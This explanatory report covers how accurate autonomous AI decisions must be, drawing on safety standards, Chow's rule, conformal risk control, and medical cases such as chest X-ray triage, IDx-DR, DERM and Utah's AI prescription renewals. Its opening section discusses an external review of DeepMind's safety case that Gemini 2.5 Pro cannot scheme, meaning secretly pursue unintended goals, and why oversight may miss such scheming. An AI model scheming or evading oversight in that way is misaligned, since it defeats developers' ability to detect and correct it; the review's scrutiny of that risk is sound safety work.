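A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation needed to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

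*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind had not provided a criticality assessment, so nobody could tell whether the evidence was strong enough for the risk. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months.

The reviewers made their own estimate using the car standard's three ratings. Severity was high because the safety case was about severe harm. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", and could be high if the model was available throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Controllability was uncertain because scheming is by definition hard to notice, and people checking an AI system's work may trust it too much or tire of its alerts. The reviewers concluded that the system probably belonged in a high category,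 which in cars or aircraft would require the strictest assurance.

Much of DeepMind's safety case depends on human oversight, because DeepMind assumes that ordinary checks would stop any model less stealthy than the most skilled humans. The reviewers found no evidence from real use of how well those checks work, so the safety case had no measure of how often they catch problems. The reviewers also point to accidents in which ordinary checks failed even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

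The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have done a criticality analysis without publishing it. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model or had written it purely as research. They add that the gap is typical of the field.

### Applying the standards to learned models

These standards indicate when an AI developer should demand more of a system, but they are less useful for working out how accurate it must be. MIL-STD-882E prescribes analysis and tests, and the Department of Defense explains that estimating how likely a single piece of software is to fail is "difficult at best". Software usually serves one purpose, so its developers can't rely on failure records as they can with a mass-produced valve. In ISO 26262, a hazard's risk level doesn't depend on a failure rate, which slides from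 the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center describe as a strength.

A team can therefore do all the required work and still have an inaccurate model. Some of that work, such as code review, is also less useful for AI. With ordinary braking software, engineers decide in advance how the car will respond to its sensors, and colleagues can check those decisions by reading the code. Lohn points out that nobody explicitly makes these decisions for a learned model, which computes its response when it encounters the situation, after testing has ended.

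Where the standards imply failure rates, learned models have tended to miss them by a wide margin. In 2020, the best image classifiers chose the right label 80% to 90% of the time, and their top five predictions included it more than 90% of the time. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would have to be 99.999997% accurate to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the most lenient rate in aviation. Models have improved greatly since then, but some still fall short of even the lowest level in IEC 61508, which allows about one failure in ten uses. In an evaluation cited by Wójcik and colleagues, TrialGPT, a system that checks patients against the entry criteria of clinical trials, was wrong in 12.7% of its judgements.

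The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one mislabelled image rarely causes an accident. A car's camera captures a pedestrian in many images, and the car needs to recognise the pedestrian in only some of them. But if an unusual coat causes an error in one image, it will probably cause one in the next, so the images aren't independent chances to recognise the pedestrian.

Lohn also acknowledges that image classifiers already outperformed people on the same test, and that engineers have spent a century designing dependable systems around fallible human operators. He thinks licensing AI systems as we license pilots, with exams and supervised hours, is a promising idea but not one for the near future. He notes that differences among human operators give some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way, whereas thousands of cars running the same model would share its mistakes.

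Engineers often make a system dependable by combining independent parts that are each less dependable. Under ISO 26262, two independent components that each meet level B can together meet level D. Some military analysts assume in their calculations that the software will always fail, according to a presentation hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association. The other safeguards then have to make the system safe enough by themselves.

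The same approach can work for AI. Suppose a model fails to notice one pedestrian in 100, and a separate radar system that can stop the car also misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, the car misses one pedestrian in 10,000. Without the radar, the model would have to be a hundred times more reliable to achieve the same result. But if the radar misses one in ten of the pedestrians the model misses, perhaps because both do badly in heavy rain, the car misses one in 1,000. A second copy of the same model would add almost nothing, because it would miss nearly all the same pedestrians.

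A developer can also lower the exposure rating by limiting where the system works, for example by keeping driverless cars to places with dry, sunny weather. Or the system can detect that a situation is unlike its training data and hand control to a person. Lohn warns that this helps less as automation increases, because there may be nobody ready to take over. A car can pull over instead, but a system that decides on benefits would need a safe default, such as continuing to pay until a caseworker can review the claim.

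## Automating only the cases the system gets right

In selective automation, a system decides the cases it is likely to get right and sends the rest to people. For example, a benefits system can send a doubtful claim to a caseworker and keep paying the claimant until the caseworker can look at it. Selective automation lets an agency use a system that would make too many mistakes if it decided every case, provided the system's confidence scores separate reliable answers from doubtful ones.

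For each case, the model gives an answer and a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If the confidence reaches a cut-off, the answer takes effect without review. Otherwise, a person decides the case. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) presents this as an alternative to letting every error through or limiting the system to the number of cases reviewers can handle.

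### Chow's rule

The best cut-off depends on how much a review costs compared with an error. Let *r* be the cost of a review as a fraction of the harm one error does, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If the model's confidence is *p*, an automatic decision has a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong, so its expected cost is 1 − *p* errors. Referring the case costs *r*. Automation costs no more than referral when 1 − *p* ≤ *r*, which means:

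*p* ≥ 1 − *r*

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If twenty reviews cost as much as one error, *r* is 5% and the system should decide alone only when its confidence is at least 95%. If errors become ten times as harmful and the cost of a review doesn't change, *r* falls to 0.5% and the cut-off rises to 99.5%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share *q* of the referred cases wrong, a referral costs *r* + *q*, and the cut-off becomes 1 − *r* − *q*. With a review cost of 5% and a reviewer error rate of 3%, the cut-off falls from 95% to 92%. A model with 93% confidence should then decide the case, because its 7% risk of error is smaller than the 8% cost of a referral. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a general version in which every referral has a fixed cost and the reviewer's mistakes add to it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost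 vary, which suits an office where some reviews take ten minutes and others take a day.

For yes-or-no questions, the rule produces two cut-offs, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. With a review cost of 5%, the system answers yes above 95%, answers no below 5%, and refers everything in between. The cut-offs move if one error is worse than the other. Suppose again that a false fraud charge is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, and that a perfect review costs half as much as a missed fraud. The system should then charge people only when the probability of fraud is above about 94%, leave them alone when it is below 50%, and refer the rest. Cases at 92% and 70% would therefore both go to a reviewer. Without a reviewer, a system using the cut-off formula would charge the person at 92% and leave the person at 70% alone.

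### Fewer errors or fewer reviews

*Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides alone. A higher cut-off reduces coverage and usually makes the automated decisions more accurate. Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims, and the model's confidence is 99% for 600 of them, 93% for 300 and 70% for 100. The table is based on the assumptions that these confidences match the model's actual accuracy, that reviewers get 3% of their cases wrong, and that a review costs 5% as much as an error.

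| Cut-off | Claims automated | Errors by the system | Errors by reviewers | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| 92% | 900 | 27 | 3 | 35 |
| 95% | 600 | 6 | 12 | 38 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 30 | 80 |

The 92% cut-off from Chow's rule has the lowest total cost. Its automated decisions are 97% accurate on average, because most of them are well above the cut-off. A 95% cut-off reduces errors from 30 to 18 but requires four times as many reviews. Referring every case for review leads to as many errors as the 92% cut-off and costs more than twice as much.

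### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Doctors order chest X-rays more often than any other scan, and many of them are normal. In autonomous reporting, an AI system estimates how likely each X-ray is to be abnormal, reports those below a cut-off as normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. A hospital can set the cut-off by choosing what share of abnormal X-rays the system must flag. Doctors call this share sensitivity, which is the same as recall.

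*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of the X-rays abnormal and 730 normal or nearly so. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the sensitivity.

| Required sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared (of 730) | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of all X-rays automated |
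|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |
| 99% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |

Raising the tool's setting from 98% to 99% halves the mistakes and sends only 41 more normal X-rays to radiologists. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% prevents about 11 more mistakes but sends radiologists another 165 normal X-rays, nearly half of those the tool had cleared. In one 67-year-old patient, the tool missed a tumour at the 98% setting and caught it at 99%, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). The radiologist who first read that X-ray had reported the tumour.

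The Danish study also gives a reason to demand more of an unreviewed system than of a person. The radiologists' original reports flagged only 87.2% of the abnormal X-rays. When Plesner and colleagues set the tool to the same sensitivity, it missed the same number of abnormal X-rays, but 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. The tool needed a sensitivity of 95.4% to make as few critical misses as the radiologists. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI doesn't.

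Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a much larger trial in the United Kingdom. They tested a commercial tool for a year at five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, meaning that the tool's outputs didn't affect patients' care. The tool classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, about 20%, with a sensitivity of 97%. Experts reviewed its disagreements with the radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues estimate the miss rate at 0.05% of all X-rays, but radiologists would still read the 80% that the tool didn't classify as normal. Among the X-rays that nobody would read, the miss rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

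Chow's reasoning can help a hospital choose between two settings. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, tested both on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. At the manufacturer's default, which was designed to find disease rather than to pick out normal X-rays, the AI cleared 753 X-rays, 28 of which showed urgent findings. At a stricter setting, it cleared 314, 4 of which showed urgent findings. The default therefore saves 439 more readings but misses 24 more urgent findings. It is the better choice only if saving about 18 readings is worth missing one urgent finding, which few doctors would accept. Radiologists would have missed some of the 24 too, but even if they had missed half, the default would add one missed urgent finding for every 37 readings saved.

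The trade-off is harder to judge in breast screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI system tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these examinations, and doctors confirmed cancer in 45 of them, about one in 5,800.

Coverage also depends on who the patients are. In an earlier Danish study, the system could have automated about 8% of all chest X-rays but 11.6% of those from outpatients, who are more often healthy, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, including one of over a million X-rays in India. They calculated that the Indian system cleared 99.8% of the X-rays, and that only about 0.1% of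 those it cleared were abnormal. It missed a third of the abnormal X-rays (1,011 of 3,033), but the error rate among cleared X-rays was still very low because, as with the melanoma app, hardly anyone in the sample was ill.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, although their own study is the most favourable of the very large ones. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the studies define "normal" differently. Higher coverage may therefore simply reflect a looser definition.

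### What a statistical guarantee covers

A cut-off that worked well on test cases may have done so by luck. *Conformal risk control* is a way of choosing a cut-off that takes this into account. The agency collects *n* cases with known answers and, for each possible cut-off, counts the cases *k* that the system would decide alone and get wrong. If α is the highest tolerable rate of such errors, the agency uses the lowest cut-off for which:

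(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 cases and a limit of 1%, the agency can accept up to nine errors. With fewer than 99 cases, even zero errors would not meet the limit, so the agency must refer every case. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next case will be an error. The method ensures that, on average, the chance of the system deciding the next case alone and getting it wrong is at most α.

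This chance is a share of all cases, like the 0.05% in the British trial. If the agency automates 20% of its cases under a 1% limit, up to 5% of its automated decisions could be wrong. The method can't directly limit the error rate among automated decisions, because it works only for measures that never rise as the cut-off rises. A higher cut-off can raise that error rate by removing proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch mention another approach, which treats the choice of cut-off as a series of statistical tests.

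Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, limits the error rate among automated decisions with 95% confidence. Shen tested eleven small language models on two sets of questions, using 200 questions from each set to choose the cut-offs for automating answers. Of the 22 combinations of model and question set, three qualified for a 20% error limit and none for a 10% limit. The best model got 8.1% of its automated answers wrong in the later test, but 200 questions were too few to establish in advance that its error rate would be below 10%.

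Both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the test cases, so the guarantee no longer holds if a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating sicker patients. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where 4 of 346 patients had a collapsed lung. The AI found three, yet 99.7% of its all-clears were correct. If a fifth of patients had a collapsed lung and the AI still missed a quarter of them, at least about 6% of its all-clears would be wrong.

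Performance also varies between hospitals. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, tested ten published models on 466,135 X-rays from six countries. With sensitivity set at 95% for each kind of abnormality, the best two models cleared only 37% of the X-rays that didn't show it. Most models did worse on unseen hospital collections than on public datasets, and the share cleared by three leading models was 9 to 15 percentage points lower. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A hospital that copies another's cut-off also risks lower sensitivity, so Xu and colleagues want prospective studies of how well fixed cut-offs transfer.

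### Language models' stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for one. Alves and Vermeersch tried this with a small model on 10,705 questions, nearly all of which it could answer from a passage of text. The stated confidences looked well calibrated, differing from how often the model was right by an average of 7 percentage points.

The confidence scores were still almost useless for deciding which answers to automate, because right and wrong answers got similar scores. With a cut-off of 50%, the system would have automated nearly every answer and been right 82% of the time, compared with 80% with no cut-off. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated if 80% of its answers are right, but no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

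Shen proves that rescaling the confidences doesn't change the trade-off between errors and coverage if the answers stay ranked in the same order. Some of Shen's models were badly overconfident. The typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model, even those that did no better than guessing.

Alves and Vermeersch got better results by training a small classifier to predict from the language model's internal state whether its answer was correct. With a cut-off of 50%, the automated answers were 95% accurate and included 76% of all correct answers, so the system would have handled about 65% of the questions alone. The classifier's scores were less well calibrated than the stated confidences, with an average calibration gap of 22 points, but they ranked the answers much better. A developer can correct for poor calibration by testing different cut-offs. The classifier did less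 well on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Alves and Vermeersch, who work for the company Egen AI, tested only one model, which is tiny by current standards.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, how confident it had to be before answering, and its refusals followed the instruction closely. Without an instruction, it declined to answer about half the time when its confidence was around 74%. A developer can therefore get a model to apply a cut-off, but this reduces errors only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

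### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule, as described so far, assumes that reviewers have the same error rate in every case. In *learning to defer*, a developer trains the system on cases that include both the correct answer and an expert's answer, so that it refers the cases where the expert is likely to do better. Suppose 20 reviews are as bad as one error. If the system is 90% accurate on one kind of X-ray and radiologists are 99% accurate, automating 100 of these X-rays leads to about 10 errors. Referring them leads to about one error and 100 reviews, which together are as bad as six errors, so a radiologist should read them. If the system is 85% accurate on another kind and radiologists are 80% accurate, automating 100 leads to about 15 errors and referring them is as bad as 25, so the system should decide these cases even though its confidence is lower. Shen notes that this approach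 requires experts' answers and retraining, which can be impractical for an organisation that has bought a finished model.

Other methods learn when a system should decline to answer, regardless of who takes over the case. One estimates how closely a case resembles data on which the model performs well, and refers the case if the resemblance is too weak. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves that, for any penalty for referral, some version of this method makes the same choices as Chow's rule. The best possible rule refers a case when the model's probabilities are too far from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so these methods also depend on good estimates.

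### Groups, queues and hard cases

A cut-off can meet its overall target even if the error rate is much higher for a minority group. Suppose a tenth of automated decisions concern one group, and 5.5% of those decisions are wrong, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. The overall error rate is then 1%. Nash and colleagues note that some studies of chest X-rays found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues write that this kind of bias is more likely when the training data don't represent the patients. A hospital could set a stricter cut-off for the group, but it would need enough test cases to choose one, and more patients in the group would have to wait for a radiologist.

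A system can also refer more cases than the staff can review. If it refers 1,000 cases a day and reviewers can decide 700, 6,000 cases will be waiting after 20 working days. The agency can hire more reviewers, rush its current ones, let people wait, or lower the cut-off. A shortage of reviewers effectively raises *r*, because each review delays somebody else's. If *r* rises from 5% to 10% and reviewers still get 3% of cases wrong, the cut-off falls from 92% to 87%. The agency should then check whether the extra errors are tolerable.

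Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited over 30 days for a report. Autonomous reporting could shorten that queue, but not by much if the cut-off is so strict that the system clears only 9% of X-rays, as happened in Denmark.

Reviewers may have a higher error rate when the system handles the easy cases. People who get 3% of all cases wrong might get 20% of the referred ones wrong. If avoiding a review is worth accepting an extra 5 percentage points of error, Chow's rule would then lower the cut-off to 75%, because a person would do little better than the machine. When the stakes are high, neither may be accurate enough, and the agency needs more evidence, such as another scan or a call to a claimant's employer.

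Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only difficult X-rays will tire more quickly and gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like. They suggest mixing in randomly chosen X-rays that the AI has classified as normal. This would also let the hospital check for abnormalities the AI missed, which radiologists would otherwise never see.

Such a check must cover many X-rays to be informative. If the hospitals in the British trial had re-read one in twenty of the X-rays that the AI called normal, they would have re-read about 620 in the year and found one or two of the 31 significant misses. If the miss rate had doubled, they would have found about three, and the difference could easily be chance. A hospital that wants to notice a decline within months must re-read a much larger share, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

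## Medical AI that acts without a clinician

A hospital that re-reads a sample of the X-rays an AI system has cleared finds errors only after the patients have gone home. In the radiology societies' 2024 joint statement, Brady and colleagues call for "stringent performance standards" and continuous testing for AI that makes diagnoses without a radiologist. They warn that a failing system may keep giving wrong results until the hospital has enough data to confirm the failure.

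With nearly all the AI tools in use when the paper was written, a radiologist would usually notice a faulty result before finalising the report. The hospital could also compare the tool's output with the radiologist's report in every case to see whether the tool was becoming less accurate. A hospital that removes the radiologist loses that check and most of the data it would use to monitor the tool's accuracy.

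Brady and colleagues suggest that hospitals could get an earlier warning by checking whether new scans resemble the ones the system was trained on, or by running a second model and looking for differences in their results. They also want staff to have a simple way to switch the system off. They don't say how accurate an autonomous system should be.

### How device rules take account of a reviewer

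In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix that sorts medical software into four risk categories, from I (lowest) to IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and what role the software's output plays in care.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
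|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that gives a doctor background information about a possible stroke is in category II, while software whose diagnosis of a stroke leads directly to treatment is in category IV. As in the military standard for software, the category depends on both the stakes and the software's influence. But the software's influence doesn't directly measure how much a doctor reviews its output, because a doctor may still check a diagnosis before acting on it. The matrix also contains no error rates, so a developer can't use it to work out how much more accurate a category IV system must be.

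A US law passed in 2016 exempts some software from medical device regulation. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It said it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

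The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the recommendation, and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors doctors catch. Green's objection to oversight rules applies here too, because software can avoid FDA scrutiny even if doctors accept everything it recommends.

### The first autonomous eye test

Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to screen for the disease without a specialist interpreting the results. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

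Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported the results of their trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They recruited 900 people at ten clinics and could analyse the results of 819. Before the trial, the developers set targets for the system of detecting at least 85% of patients with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly clearing at least 82.5% of the other patients (its specificity).

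| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the test referred | 85% | 87% (173 of 198) |
| Patients without it whom the test cleared | 82.5% | 90% (556 of 621) |

The test passed, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so its true sensitivity could have been below the 85% target. A regulator who wanted the whole interval above the target would have required a higher measured sensitivity or a larger trial.

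The test missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease, or about one in eight. A miss is less dangerous here than it would be for a disease that kills within weeks, because retinopathy usually develops over years and patients are supposed to be tested again after one. If errors on the two tests were independent, about 1.6% of patients with the disease would be missed both times. The true figure is probably higher, because damage that is hard to see one year may still be hard to see the next.

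### DERM and the second reader

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, checks skin lesions for cancer using smartphone photographs, usually taken through a magnifying lens. It reports the most serious condition whose cut-off the lesion passes, even if a harmless condition is more likely. In the National Health Service (NHS), patients whose lesions it classifies as benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. A dermatologist reviews the others.

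Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) allow hospitals to act on DERM's outputs without a clinician reviewing them, though a hospital may add a second reader. The instructions exclude children, lesions under nails or on the palms and soles, and lesions obscured by hair or tattoos. DERM doesn't account for the patient's age or changes in the lesion, and it doesn't screen for some rare cancers.

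*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) examined the use of DERM at two NHS trusts. The company had set DERM's cut-offs to find at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas and two precancerous conditions. DERM was certified to discharge patients without a clinician, but a dermatologist working with the company checked every discharge within 48 hours. The company updated DERM partway through the study, so the table shows two versions.

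| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM would have discharged | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader stopped | 583 | 734 |
| Skin cancers among the stopped discharges | 12 | 0 |
| Stopped patients whom a hospital dermatologist then discharged | 206 | 270 |

With version A, the second readers stopped about 49 discharges for every cancer they caught. With version B, they stopped a larger share of discharges and caught no cancers. Some of these interventions may have been right because the patient needed treatment for something else. But the hospital dermatologists discharged over a third of the patients whom the second readers had kept on the pathway.

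Finding no cancers in 1,783 discharges is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 600, by the rule of three. Even this limit assumes any missed cancer would have come to light. The 1,049 patients whom both DERM and the second reader cleared didn't routinely have biopsies, although none had come back with a cancer diagnosis by the time of the study. Several of the study's authors worked for Skin Analytics.

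The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) compares DERM with dermatologists. In one study, DERM found 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs found 97%. In another, DERM found 96% and dermatologists who saw patients in person found 93.8%. But DERM correctly cleared only 45% of the patients without cancer in that study, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists.

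Neither study tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equally sensitive. The NICE committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but this does not show that they were equally sensitive. More recently, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that in DERM's first three months at a hospital in North West England, it found 95.3% of cancers and dermatologists found 88.5%. However, a smaller share of DERM's positive results were correct than of the dermatologists'.

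NICE initially recommended more research before wider use, but in May 2025 it approved DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. The approval requires regular monitoring, and a health professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says a hospital should consider starting with a second reader for every patient, then move to autonomous use once it is confident in its local practice. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

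The rule for darker skin exists because evidence is lacking, not because DERM has a known fault there. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on patients with the two darkest skin types, and only one was a skin cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is far too few to estimate sensitivity. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that the rule sends 2–4% of patients to a clinician, so the extra review adds little work. The company told the committee that clinicians are themselves less accurate on darker skin, so the review may also achieve less than NICE hopes.

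NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) calls for data on DERM both with and without a second reader. It also suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM, to detect automation bias. Clinicians could also disagree less often because DERM has improved, so the company would need to plant errors or check later diagnoses to tell the difference.

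### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient answers questions online, and the system either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the request to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

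The system can't start or change a treatment, and it can't renew controlled drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injectable drugs among the exclusions. These limits reduce the chance of misuse and the harm a wrong renewal can do. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a doctor before the patient gets the drug.

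Utah plans to withdraw doctors' review in three phases. In the first, a doctor must authorise each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals afterwards, and in the third they check a random sample. Accounts differ on the details. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients and a second in which doctors review every decision for the next 1,000. Becker's instead gives the first figure as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

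The renewals will therefore be unreviewed decisions from the second phase on, although a doctor who finds an error within days may still reach the patient in time.

Doctronic reported results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the others, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal 97% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, these figures imply:

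- 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor would question about 65 and both doctors about 22
- 280 referrals to a doctor, of which doctors would consider about 87 overly cautious

The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The doctors work for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewing doctor might not know about it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the trial should require access to patients' existing health records, partly by comparing this with the information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions.

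About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the trial benefited patients.

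A phase of 250 patients is too small to detect rare harms. If none of them suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Adding another 1,000 patients without a serious error would lower that limit to 0.24%. The evidence from before the trial doesn't show how rare serious errors are, because it came from a different task. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a company study of urgent-care appointments, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99% of cases.

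In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the trial's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the trial only after it started. The state kept the trial going and set up a joint working group with the board. After seven months, the trial was still in its first phase, and the state had begun an independent review of the results.

Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many referrals too cautious. This would amount to lowering the system's cut-off. The extra approvals would come from cases the system now refers, so the 91% agreement rate wouldn't apply to them. The state would need to have doctors review the adjusted system before relying on it.

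### Accuracy and what happens to patients

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 American experts how established principles of research ethics apply to trials of AI that works without a specialist. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive surveys and tries to reach agreement. The experts considered the diabetic-eye test as an example. Michael Abràmoff, who led the test's 2018 trial and founded the company that makes it, co-authored the study.

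The panel split almost evenly on whether evaluating medical AI differs significantly from evaluating any other treatment or test. In the final meeting, the panellists agreed that some differences exist but disagreed about how large they are and whether they call for a new ethical framework. Many thought the main concerns, such as bias and poor access to treatment, were familiar from earlier medical research.

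At least 80% of respondents to the second survey agreed that the eye test should first be compared with the care an ophthalmologist would provide. In an earlier round, a few had argued that a test worse than a specialist could still be valuable, because many patients never see one. Others worried that poorer patients would get a cheap machine while richer ones saw a doctor. This worry applied less to the eye test, which had outperformed clinicians on average. The panel's nine recommendations include checking for bias before deployment, testing in different clinics, and finding out whether patients can get treatment after a positive result.

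Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, writes that autonomy can amplify familiar risks even if it doesn't create wholly new ones, because there may be nobody checking each result and an error can be repeated many times. She argues that accuracy is necessary but that a trial should compare everything that happens to patients with and without the AI. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy. If a test detects 87 of them but only half of those get an appointment, about 44 are treated. If a less accurate service detects 70 and treats 90% of them, 63 are treated. Nichol and colleagues cite the kind of evidence Sullivan wants, a randomised trial in which the eye test increased both screening and follow-up among young people.

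She also notes that an eye doctor may spot other problems, such as a swollen optic nerve, that a test for retinopathy would miss. Comparing the two only on retinopathy would leave out these missed problems. Sullivan wants researchers to decide before a trial how large a difference between groups of patients is acceptable and what they will do if the trial finds a larger one, such as restricting the system's use or not deploying it.

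### Whether the bar was higher

The diabetic-eye test had to meet explicit targets, and it outperformed clinicians. But its trial doesn't show that the FDA would have accepted lower accuracy if a doctor had reviewed each result. The FDA has at least considered varying its accuracy requirements according to the user's expertise. In a presentation to its advisers, it asked what sensitivity and specificity would be acceptable for skin-lesion software, depending on the type of cancer and whether the user was a dermatologist, another health professional or a member of the public.

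DermaSensor, a skin-cancer device that the FDA authorised in 2024, supports a doctor's decision rather than replacing it. It found 95.5% of the cancers in its main trial, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA records. That is about the same sensitivity as autonomous DERM's, so a doctor's oversight didn't come with lower sensitivity here. DermaSensor correctly cleared only 20.7% of the lesions without cancer, a worse result than DERM's. But its trial included only lesions suspicious enough for a biopsy, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

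DERM gives a better comparison, because hospitals can use it with or without a second reader. Thomas and colleagues describe one set of sensitivity targets, although the product's certification allowed both uses. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM finds 95% of cancers alone, a health professional's review would raise this to about 98%. The reviewer would therefore catch about three of every five cancers that DERM misses. To do as well without a reviewer, DERM would need to find about 98% of cancers by itself.

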